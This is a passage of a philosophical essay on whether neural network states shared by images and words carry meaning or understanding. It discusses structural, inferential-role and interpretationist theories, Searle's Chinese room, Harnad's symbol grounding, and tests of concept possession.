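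Success is harder to establish because language and the world often have similar structures. In a study by Abdou and colleagues, the similarities among language models' states for colour words partly matched the similarities people perceive among colours. Williams notes that the models might be exploiting patterns in how people use the words, which happen to resemble the pattern among the colours. Likewise, the eye state might be near the nose state because the model uses facts about faces, or because people often write "eyes" and "nose" together. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need cases where word usage doesn't match anatomy, such as "the eye of a potato" and "the eye of a needle", where there is no nose.

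Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, explains how a transformer can use relations among its states. Each attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, compares pairs of vectors by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. This sum, called the dot product, helps determine how much information passes between the two positions, so a relation between vectors affects later processing. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress their input into one state vector and have no operation for computing relations between embeddings, the vectors for individual inputs.

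Mallory uses this difference to distinguish analogue structure from structural representation. A set of states has analogue structure if relations among the states mirror relations among the things they stand for. The relations themselves represent something only if some operation uses them. Transformers also contain purely nominal representations, such as some ways of numbering tokens, in which the relations between numbers mean nothing. So Mallory thinks it is a mistake to look for a single kind of vehicle or a single format in the whole network.

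Mallory has also revised a condition that affects whether a picture and a word can have the same content. His original definitions used a partial isomorphism, which preserves relations while matching each vehicle with a different content. After criticism from Corey Maley, Mallory now prefers homomorphism, which also preserves relations but lets several vehicles have the same content. Suppose a network has one state for drawn eyes and another for the word "eye". The original condition would rule out giving both the same content, but the revised one allows both to mean "eye", as long as each has the right relations to the other states.

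### Can structure make content unambiguous?

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tries to measure how far structure fixes content. Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation *R* as the conditional entropy *H*(*I* | *R*), the uncertainty that remains about its interpretation *I* once we know *R*. For a single representation with possible interpretations *i*:

ambiguity = −Σ *p*(*i* | *R*) log₂ *p*(*i* | *R*)

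If "eye" and "eye or the word 'eye'" were equally likely interpretations of the eye state, its ambiguity would be 1 bit. If "eye" had a probability of 0.9, the ambiguity would be about 0.47 bits, and it would be zero if either interpretation were certain.

Lässig tested the idea on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with ten output units, one for each digit. Lässig shuffled the units and asked whether their connections alone revealed which digit each unit stood for.

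1. Measure how similar the incoming weights are for every pair of output units. This gives a ten-by-ten table for each network.
2. Average the tables of five networks whose units have known labels, to make a reference table.
3. For each test network, try all 10! = 3,628,800 orderings of its units, and choose the one whose table is closest to the reference.

The method identified every unit correctly in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some hidden units during training. It identified 38 per cent of the units in networks trained without dropout and 12 per cent in untrained ones, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Trained networks recognised digits about equally well with or without dropout. The method also worked across networks with different hidden layers, but with only two output units it did no better than chance, because the similarity between two units is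 the same whichever one we start from. Accuracy relative to chance rose with the number of units, and so with the number of relations between them.

Lässig concludes that relations can determine what a state represents without an external decoder. Lässig replies to the objection that the matching method is itself a decoder by arguing that the pattern it finds is already present in the networks, whereas a file format such as JPEG is an arbitrary convention.

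That is right about the pattern, but people supplied the digit labels. If Lässig had named the reference units after ten Greek gods, the method would have matched the test units to the gods with the same accuracy. Newman's objection applies again, because the method shows that a unit in one network occupies the same position as a unit in another, but not that either unit is about sevens.

Lässig acknowledges part of the problem. The experiments measure *H*(*I* | *R*, *C*), where the context *C* includes the dataset, the kind of network and the decoder's target. Lässig hopes that a universal decoder could infer the context from structure too. A classifier already identified, with 99.8 per cent accuracy, whether a dropout-trained network had learned digits or images from another dataset, Fashion-MNIST. But that classifier was also trained on examples that people had labelled by source, so it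 does not remove the need for some link to the world outside the network.

The result for ordinary training raises another difficulty for Lässig's measure. A network trained without dropout recognises sevens just as well as one trained with it, and its "seven" unit plays the same part in producing its answers. It would be strange if the unit's content were less definite because its weights are less distinctively related to those of the other units. The measure is better as a test of how much we can learn about content from structure than as a theory of what content is.

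### What follows from the state

Inferential role theories hold that a state's content is its role in reasoning. Someone who judges that a thing is an eye can conclude that it is for seeing and that its owner probably has another. If a drawing of an eye and the word "eye" both activate the same network state, and the state supports these conclusions in both cases, then on these theories it has the same content in both.

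An experiment Chalmers discusses suggests that a language model's inferences can be patchy. Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers also notes that the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, so the edits seem to affect particular words more than concepts.

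The usual objection to inferential role theories is that they are holistic, an objection Fodor and Lepore also raised against Churchland. If every inference contributes to content, two networks trained on slightly different data could almost never share a concept. If only some inferences count, the theory needs a principled way to choose them, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The objection is weaker when we compare pictures and words within one network, because the network processes both using the same background knowledge.

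A second objection is that inferences between meaningless states would not produce meaning. The rules for "and" let us combine two claims into one and take either claim out again. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a model could follow these rules without expressing the concept of "and", because it would also have to combine things that already express claims. Some inferential role theorists respond by defining the roles by the grammatical form of sentences. But a purely formal role for "eye" would again fail to determine what the word is about.

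*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related doubt about Piantadosi and Hill's application of the philosopher Gilbert Harman's inferential theory to language models. The doubt is that human reasoning builds on existing non-linguistic representations, which language models lack. The review allows that such models may develop states that track the outside world, citing Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence of spatial and temporal structure in Llama-2. The objection is weaker for a model that takes images, because it also receives non-linguistic information.

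### Interpreting the whole system

Davidson and Dennett begin with behaviour and ask which beliefs and goals would make the most sense of it. Davidson's interpreter assumes a speaker is mostly reasonable and mostly right, and assigns beliefs accordingly. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. If a chess program regularly defends its queen, for example, we can predict its moves by treating it as believing the queen is under attack.

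On this view, content belongs primarily to the whole system, and the eye state has content only insofar as it helps produce the behaviour we interpret. If the model's answers make sense on the assumption that it believes a figure has two eyes, then it has that belief, whether the source was a drawing or a sentence. The belief could be the same even if the internal states differed.

Behaviour may not settle what a network believes, because several interpretations may fit it equally well. In Tang and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-5 often gave different answers to the text and image versions of a problem. An interpreter could say that the model had one set of beliefs and often misread the images, or that it had no settled beliefs about those problems. Looking only at behaviour also seems to count too many things as thinkers. Ned Block imagined a machine that gave sensible replies by looking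 each one up in a vast table. Its behaviour would support attributing many beliefs to it, but many philosophers deny that it would think at all.

### The theories compared

| Theory | Does the eye state have content? | Which content? | Is it the same for picture and word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational (Dretske's basic definition) | Yes, if it reliably carries information | "Drawing of an eye or the word 'eye'" | Yes, because the content covers both |
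| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | Yes, if its other causes depend on one of them | "Eye", if both responses depend on a connection with eyes; otherwise unsettled | Yes, if both depend on that connection |
| Teleological (Millikan, Neander, Shea) | Yes, if training gave it a function | "Eye" or "people would write 'eye' here", depending on the feedback | Yes, if it has one function for both |
| Structural | Yes, if the network exploits its relations | Whatever those relations match in a way that explains success | Yes, and two separate states could also share the content |
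| Inferential role | Yes, if the network reasons with it | "Eye", if the right conclusions follow | To the extent that the same conclusions follow |
| Interpretationist (Davidson, Dennett) | Only through its part in the whole system | Whatever makes best sense of the behaviour | Yes, if one interpretation fits the responses to both |

Most theories would allow a network's states to have the same content for the picture and the word, but this alone is weak evidence of a shared concept. An alarm that sounds for both smoke and steam gives the same signal each time without having a concept that covers both. It matters more which content the picture and the word share, and the theories disagree about that.

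Combining theories may help. Chalmers favours an account in which something like information fixes the content of perception and inferential role fixes that of thought. On such an account, the eye state's response to pictures could connect it with visible eyes, while the conclusions that follow from it could rule out the content "eye or the word 'eye'". Suppose we show the model a sheet of paper with only the word "eye" on it and ask whether anything on the paper could see. If the model treats the word as an eye, it might say yes. If it says no, but says yes to the same question about a living face, it distinguishes eyes from their name even if one state is active for both. This test could reveal failures like CLIP's confusion of an apple labelled "iPod" with an iPod.

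### Is the content only the investigator's gloss?

Some philosophers doubt that internal states have any content to explain. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) describes a view of this kind in neuroscience, on which the content attributed to a state comes from scientists' own practice. It cites the philosopher Frances Egan, who calls talk of neural representation an "informal gloss". On this view, the real explanation of the eye state would consist of vectors and weights, and the label "eye" would only make that explanation easier to follow.

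Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) argue for a similar position on neural networks in *Rejecting Cognitivism*. A programmer who builds a simple symbol-processing machine decides what each symbol stands for, but nobody does this for a network's hidden units. Engineers often extract activation vectors from one network and reuse them for another task. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this makes the vectors representations for the scientist and not for the network. They add that each vector corresponds to one particular input, such as a single image, and that nobody can perfectly recover the input from it.

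These last two points are weaker than they seem. Many different activation vectors can share a direction, and that direction may correspond to something general, such as eyes. Dretske argued that forming a concept requires discarding detail, so if the network has formed one, we should expect to be unable to recover the whole image.

Duede (2023) makes a more limited criticism in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, arguing that the evidence did not justify a general belief that networks' units and weights represent individual aspects of the world. For this reason, Duede considers networks more like a lattice gas model of a fluid than a simple regression model. Nearly every variable in a simple regression model corresponds to something in the world. The parts of a lattice gas model do not correspond to individual parts of the fluid, but the model as a whole reproduces large-scale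 patterns of flow.

Later work has found many more candidates for such parts, but it also gives sceptics some support. Chalmers describes a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that extracted up to 34 million features. Just under half seemed interpretable, with Claude itself doing the interpreting. One feature was active when the model was being sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. A label can therefore describe what the system is doing when a feature is active without giving the feature's content.

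Interventions provide a first reply to the sceptic. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that they could read the positions of the pieces from its internal states. When they changed a state to indicate a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network's moves fit the altered board better. This effect does not depend on how anyone describes the state. But a sceptic can accept the effect and still say that the numbers in the network explain it, without mentioning pieces or squares.

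The stronger reply is that content explains why a network succeeds or fails, which a description of the network alone cannot do. In Williams's example, a complete account of the weights would let us predict the answer "Warsaw" both before and after Poland moves its capital. But the account doesn't refer to Poland or to Warsaw as a place, so it cannot explain why that answer is correct before the move and wrong after it. Similarly, if a model counts the eyes in drawings correctly because its eye state varies with them, we can predict that it will miscount when buttons on a coat activate that state. The content "eye" helps explain both the correct counts and the errors.

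Sceptics can still ask who decides what counts as success. A partial answer is that training feedback shaped the weights before any investigator labelled the eye state. But people chose that feedback, so this does not show that the standard of success, or the content that depends on it, belongs to the machine.

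## Whether a machine's states mean anything to the machine

Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, describes a "weather rock" that hangs in an Australian club's garden. According to its sign, it is raining when the rock is wet and windy when the rock swings. The rock carries information about the weather but, unlike a thermometer, was not made for this purpose. Müller asks whether a thermometer represents the temperature by itself (original intentionality) or only for its makers (derived intentionality). The same question arises for a network state that stands for cups in both photographs and sentences. Does it do so by itself, or only for the people who trained the network and read its answers?

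### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gave the best-known argument for the second answer. He was responding to some researchers' claim that a program understood the short stories it answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers infer that he did not eat it, although the story does not say so. The program could draw such inferences too.

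Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which Chinese characters to hand out in response to others, and they identify the characters only by shape. Without his knowing it, the characters he receives are a story and questions about it, and those he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still does not understand a word of Chinese. We can set out the argument like this:

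1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols only according to their shapes.
2. A person can carry out the same manipulations without understanding the symbols.
3. If that person does not understand them, carrying out the manipulations is not enough for understanding.
4. Therefore, running a program is never enough for understanding.

Searle concluded from his Chinese Room argument that nothing thinks solely because it runs the right program. This is narrower than the conclusion given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, which describes the argument as intended to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think. Searle wrote that a digital computer can think in one sense, because people think and can be described as running programs. He also allowed that an artificial device might think if it had the relevant causal powers of a brain.

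Defenders of the "systems reply" reject the third premise. They say that Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do every calculation in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argues, and he would still not understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that a person must understand whatever a system inside them understands. Suppose Searle memorises a chess program whose moves are coded as numbers. By calling out numbers, he might win games and save a threatened queen without knowing that he is playing chess. Understanding may differ from skill at chess in this respect, but memorising the rules does not show that it does.

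Searle's better objection is that, at some level of description, a stomach also processes information and runs programs. If a program with suitable inputs and outputs is enough for understanding, he sees no principled way to deny that stomachs understand. A defender of the systems reply therefore has to explain how systems that understand differ from stomachs. Without that explanation, the reply shows only that Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not settle whether the system understands it.

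### Camera images in the room

Of the replies to Searle's argument, the "robot reply" matters most for pictures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, this reply holds that if a computer were inside a robot, the robot's causal relations to things could connect the computer's symbols with the things they apply to. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms and legs. He doesn't know this and follows the rules as before, so the camera gives him only more symbols.

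But Searle could work out what a camera image shows by drawing it, which is an important difference from a Chinese character. Suppose the image reaches him as a grid of 224 by 224 numbers, with higher numbers for brighter spots. He could shade squared paper to match the numbers and see a hamburger. Drawing a Chinese character would not tell him that it means "hamburger".

If Searle shaded in the grid and saw a hamburger, he would recognise it with his own eyes and his own knowledge of hamburgers, which the program never uses. He could follow the rules without shading anything, and the output would be the same. So his argument still works if the machine's internal states are pictorial. A feature map may preserve a hamburger's layout, and later steps may use that layout, but a person could carry out those steps without knowing what the grid shows.

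The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad takes a similar view of pictures in *Representations on Representation*, a dialogue with ChatGPT. He says his criticisms of arbitrary symbols don't apply to photographs, because photographs have roughly the same shape as what they show. But he thinks this resemblance explains neither reference nor meaning, because a picture depends on an observer to interpret it.

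Searle argues that the problem remains even if the machine's states are not symbols. In the "brain simulator reply", a program simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man doing this with water pipes, opening and closing valves according to a rulebook until Chinese answers come out. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

He could do a neural network's arithmetic by hand in the same way. A language model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications per token, so at one operation per second, each token would take him about 500 years. Anyone's intuitions about such a case are probably unreliable, but the second premise does not depend on speed.

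Searle's answer to the robot reply is weak because he dismisses the camera's link to real hamburgers on the grounds that the man inside knows nothing about it. A cell in the visual cortex knows nothing about hamburgers either, yet its link to the eyes helps explain what its activity is about. According to causal theories of content, such a link can matter even if nothing inside the system knows about it. Searle points out that the robot reply adds causal relations with the world to symbol manipulation. If a robot understood partly because of those relations, it would not be a counterexample to his conclusion that running a program is not enough for understanding.

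### Harnad's solution and its pictorial layer

In 1990, Harnad asked how symbols that a system handles only by their shape could be about things in the world without getting their meaning from the people who interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells the example of a system that knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

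Harnad's solution places two kinds of non-symbolic representation beneath the symbols:

1. An iconic representation preserves the shape of what reaches the senses. With two of these, a system can judge how alike two things look.
2. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably distinguish one category from others. With this, the system can identify a horse as a horse.
3. A symbol is a name for a category, and can combine with other symbols. If "horse" and "stripes" already have this basis, someone who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes could recognise a zebra at first sight.

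The second step resembles Dretske's account of forming a concept by discarding detail. Harnad expected neural networks to supply the first two layers, with a symbolic system on top. A model that feeds an image network's output into a language model has a somewhat similar design, although its language part also computes with vectors.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this solution connects one kind of representation with another, and so leaves open how either connects with the world. If iconic representations are about horses because they resemble horses, then the resemblance provides the grounding, not the link between the two layers. The objection also applies to experiments that find one state for a picture and a word, because such a state links two processes inside the network, its processing of images and its processing of text.

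Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, replies that by grounding he means the ability to recognise and manipulate the things that words refer to. Not every word needs to be grounded this way, since he and his colleagues found that about 1,000 grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But he insists that grounding cannot be indirect "all the way down". Blind people can learn about colours from what sighted people tell them because they have already grounded many other words in their own experience. He says ChatGPT has no directly grounded words, so its words mean something only to us.

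Harnad was discussing models that handle only text. A model that identifies apples in a live camera image has part of the ability he requires, but it cannot pick one up. He would take seriously the claim that a robot understands if the robot could learn and act in the world for a lifetime as people do.

### Can vectors learned from text be about the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained only on text can have states about the world. They first distinguish five meanings of "grounding", which differ in what a representation of the word "dog" connects to.

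| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's interpretation of the word |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

They think that only referential grounding can solve the problem, since the other four lead only to further representations. On their account, a referentially grounded internal state must carry information about something in the world, and learning or evolution must have selected it because it carries that information.

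Coelho Mollo and Millière call their version of the symbol grounding problem the vector grounding problem because language models compute with vectors instead of classical symbols. Harnad replies that the symbols of vector algebra are arbitrary shapes too. The numerals are arbitrary, since we could write a vector in Roman numerals without changing what the network does, but the quantities are not, because changing 0.6 to 6 could change the answer. Still, Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that computing with vectors does not by itself connect a system with the world.

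In a 2026 post, they summarise how a text-only model could meet the two conditions. People who live in the world write the text, so it carries information about the world. We also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, through instruments and books. Selection can come from fine-tuning, because developers train chatbots to give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the world. If a state survives this training because it helps the model get facts right, it has acquired the function of tracking those facts. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in restricted domains, such as a board game where a state that tracks the pieces helps predict legal moves.

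They also argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. A model that receives photographs may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training selected states for tracking something beyond those patterns. So they agree with Searle that adding a camera is not enough, but for a different reason. The 2026 post focuses more on robot models that learn from images, language and actions together, because their success in training can depend on what the robot's actions do in the world.

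Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the model's connection with the world is borrowed from human raters. A frog whose fly detector responds to shadows goes hungry, whereas training rewards a language model for language that satisfies people. But children also depend on adults to correct them, so relying on people does not by itself make content borrowed. A stronger form of the objection is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so a state that tracks their opinions would do as well as one that tracks the facts. This has less force when success depends on something other than opinion, such as whether a program runs or a robot lifts a cup.

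*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that language models understand anything or have minds. A commenter on their post, Wojciech Kryszak, notes that engineers also tune the internal states of a PID controller, a simple device that can keep an oven at a set temperature, to guide successful behaviour. If such a controller meets their conditions for reference, a state can be about temperature without meaning anything to the device. Meeting those conditions would then be little evidence that a machine understands anything, though this does not refute their account of reference.

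### The octopus and conceptual role

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against text-only models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. The octopus has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut, so its messages seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

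According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now often answer such questions plausibly, which weakens that prediction. But the thought experiment still applies if the octopus never fails, as in the version Coelho Mollo and Millière use, because correct answers would not show that it connects its signals with anything.

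Suppose the two people also send photographs as rows of brightness values. The octopus could discover that the values form a grid and that certain round shapes often accompany the signal for "coconut". It would then know something about how coconuts look, and might have one internal state for both the word and the pictures. Bender and Koller argued about systems trained only on linguistic form, so their argument does not settle what this octopus would understand. Harnad would ask whether it could pick out a coconut on the beach.

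In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that such models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because much of meaning comes from a concept's role among other concepts. For example, you can know what a perpetual motion machine is even though there are none for the phrase to refer to. On this view, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell whether it has meanings, and knowing that it learned to predict text isn't enough.

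Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that role may be enough to give meaning to logical words such as "and", but not to words that refer to things. Relations among the states for "dog", "pet" and "furry" don't settle whether any of them is about dogs. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) treats the connection between referential and relational grounding as the most important part of the problem. Ava's two concepts of Venus refer to the same planet but play different roles in her thinking, which suggests why both kinds of grounding are needed.

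### Whose intentionality is it?

On one view, a machine's intentionality is always derived. Searle thinks that a computer's apparent intentionality exists only in the minds of the people who program and use it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends a related view of the text these models produce. A state shared by pictures and words would then be useful to people without meaning anything to the machine, like an index entry that lists both an illustration and a passage in a book.

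Philosophers who base content on function, such as Dretske, Millikan and Shea, deny that an interpreter must always supply a state's content. A frog's states are about something whether or not anyone studies frogs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) and Coelho Mollo and Millière extend this approach to language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's contents may be "alien". The state we label "cup" might track something useful for prediction that only partly overlaps with cups. The content would then belong to the machine, and "cup" would be our approximate translation of it.

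Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He imagined a drinks machine built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where a local coin triggers the same internal state. At first, we may say the machine mistakes the local coin for a quarter. If the new owners chose it because it accepts the local coin, it becomes more natural to say the machine identifies the coin correctly. Dennett thought no hidden fact about the machine decides what the state really means, and that the same is true of people.

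In another of Dennett's examples, you build a robot to protect you while you hibernate for centuries. It has to find energy, avoid dangers and make its own plans. Searle would say its intentionality derives from yours. Dennett replied that natural selection built us in a similar way, to preserve our genes, so our own intentionality is derived too. Critics can answer that natural selection has no purposes from which we could derive ours. The comparison is still useful for trained networks, because it shows that having a designer does not by itself make a system's goals unreal.

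Dennett's predictive test for having beliefs applies to both machines and people. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if we can describe it more briefly than by listing every detail. A complete list of a network's activations would let us predict its answers about a cup. If the shorter description "It believes the cup is full" lets us predict most of the same answers, whether the network receives a photograph or a sentence, Dennett would count the belief as real. He would require nothing further to make the belief mean something to the machine.

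Defenders of phenomenal intentionality think he leaves out the source of original intentionality, which they take to be conscious experience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued for this view in 2002, and Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici are among its more recent defenders. One of their reasons is that causes, functions and structure often leave content unsettled, while a conscious thought about an eye seems to be about an eye and not about "an eye or the word 'eye'". Cojocariu (2026) takes the related position that grounding is an achievement of organisms that experience the world and have concerns in it.

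A common objection to tying intentionality to consciousness is that many of our beliefs, and much of our visual processing, are unconscious at any given time. Searle replied in later work that an unconscious state can be intentional if it could become conscious. Mendelovici allows some contents to be derived from how we would interpret our own thoughts. On either view, finding that a network uses the same state for pictures and words would tell us little about original intentionality unless we also knew whether the network was conscious.

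The view that content depends on how an experience feels also has difficulty explaining how pictures and words can share content. Seeing a cup feels very different from reading "cup", yet on this view the two experiences must feel alike in some respect to share content. Some defenders answer that thinking of a cup has its own feel, which can be present in both cases.

### What it takes to have a concept

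A system might have states about cups without having the concept of a cup, just as Dretske's gear-change device registers speed without having a concept of it. We can test whether a system has a concept without first deciding whether it is conscious, although the tests are demanding.

Gareth Evans gave the best-known version of the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). It requires that someone who can think "The cup is full" and "The bowl is chipped" can also think "The cup is chipped". We could apply this across formats by teaching a network "chipped" through text and "bowl" through photographs, then testing whether it recognises a chipped bowl.

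Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested part of this ability in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*. Their network learns a vector of 20 numbers for each category of image. One module turns the vector into signals that control a second module, which classifies images as belonging to the category or not. Given the vector for "apple", for example, the network identifies images of apples.

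The researchers trained a "teacher" network on 100 categories and a "student" on 99 of them. They fitted a translation between the two networks' vectors and gave the student the teacher's vector for the missing category. Across 100 such pairs, the student classified images correctly 73 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In a separate test, they trained networks with vectors derived from how words occur in text. A network was right about 75 per cent of the time when given the word vector for a category left out of its training.

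This is rather like Harnad's zebra, because a network can use a category that it did not learn from examples in the experiment. However, a feature extractor trained on other images processed the pictures first, and it may already have learned to respond to things like apples. Every question in the task also had the form "Does this image show an X?", so the student never had to combine "apple" with "rotten" or "not". The result therefore shows that the student's category vectors are reusable, but it is little evidence about whether the student meets Evans's constraint.

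Sensitivity to error is a second requirement. The philosopher Colin Allen proposed three conditions for crediting an animal with a concept: it can tell instances from non-instances, it can detect some of its own mistakes, and it gets better as a result. Image classifiers easily meet the first condition. Training improves them, but usually through external labels or rewards, so their improvement is not clear evidence that they detect their own mistakes.

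A chatbot can also withdraw a claim during a conversation. It may have detected a mistake, or it may have learned that an apology usually follows a complaint. Researchers could use Murphy and Brostow's steering method to help distinguish these explanations. They could steer a model so that it identifies a dog in a photograph as an elephant, then show it another photograph of the same scene without steering. If the model pointed out the conflict without a hint and withdrew conclusions such as "It has a trunk", this would be better evidence of sensitivity to error than an apology.

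Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom also require that anyone who has a concept can use it in inference. A parrot can learn to say "red" whenever it sees something red. In Brandom's view, it lacks the concept because it does not treat "It is coloured" as following from "It is red", or "It is green" as ruled out. Applying a concept commits you to accepting what follows and giving up what conflicts with it, and others can ask you for reasons.

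The steered model in Murphy and Brostow's experiment did better than the parrot, since it usually answered questions about wheels and flight correctly for the new object. But commitment takes more than drawing the right consequences. GPT-5 often gave different answers to text and image versions of the same problem, and a speaker committed to both answers would have to give one up. The model answered the versions separately, so it had no chance to compare its answers. Researchers could test for commitment by showing it both answers and checking whether it resolves the conflict for good reasons and applies the correction to related questions.

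### From a shared state to understanding

Suppose researchers find that pictures of a cup and the word "cup" activate the same state in a network, and that the network uses this state. Does this show that the network understands the concept of a cup?

A machine can link a picture and a word in one state, and use that state, without understanding what they refer to. At a supermarket till, a cashier can touch a picture of bananas or type "bananas", and either input leads to the same stored record. The till uses that record to calculate the price and update the stock, but it does not understand what bananas are. The argument from a shared state to understanding therefore needs another premise, and the positions discussed above disagree about what it should be.

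| Position | What must be true besides the shared state | Evidence from networks |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | The machine has causal powers equivalent to the brain's | A program alone could not provide these |
| Harnad | The system can recognise and handle real cups | Recognition in images; handling requires a robot |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | For reference, training selected the state because it tracks cups; they do not infer understanding | Plausible for some states, hard to establish for a particular one |
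| Piantadosi and Hill | The state relates to others as the concept does | Partial, as in the questions about wheels and flight |
| Dennett | Attributing beliefs about cups predicts behaviour well | Depends on how consistent the answers are |
| Phenomenal intentionality | The machine has the right conscious experience | No agreed test |
| Evans, Allen and Brandom | The system recombines the concept, detects errors and accepts what follows | Some inference; little on the other two across formats |

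The till fails most of these tests, but a more capable till would not satisfy everyone. If it could also answer questions about bananas, notice when someone put a lemon on the scales and correct its stock records, Dennett might say it had simple beliefs. Searle would still ask whether it did anything besides run a program. They would disagree about whether those abilities are understanding or only evidence of it, and finding more shared states would not settle the disagreement.

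Understanding a concept does not require a state shared by pictures and words. People who have been blind from birth can understand the word "cup" without any state that links it to how cups look. Some people with brain damage cannot name an object when they see it but can when they touch it. They still have the concept, even though seeing the object no longer brings the word to mind. A network that handled pictures and words in separate states could also have the concept of a cup, if it could carry conclusions from one to the other.
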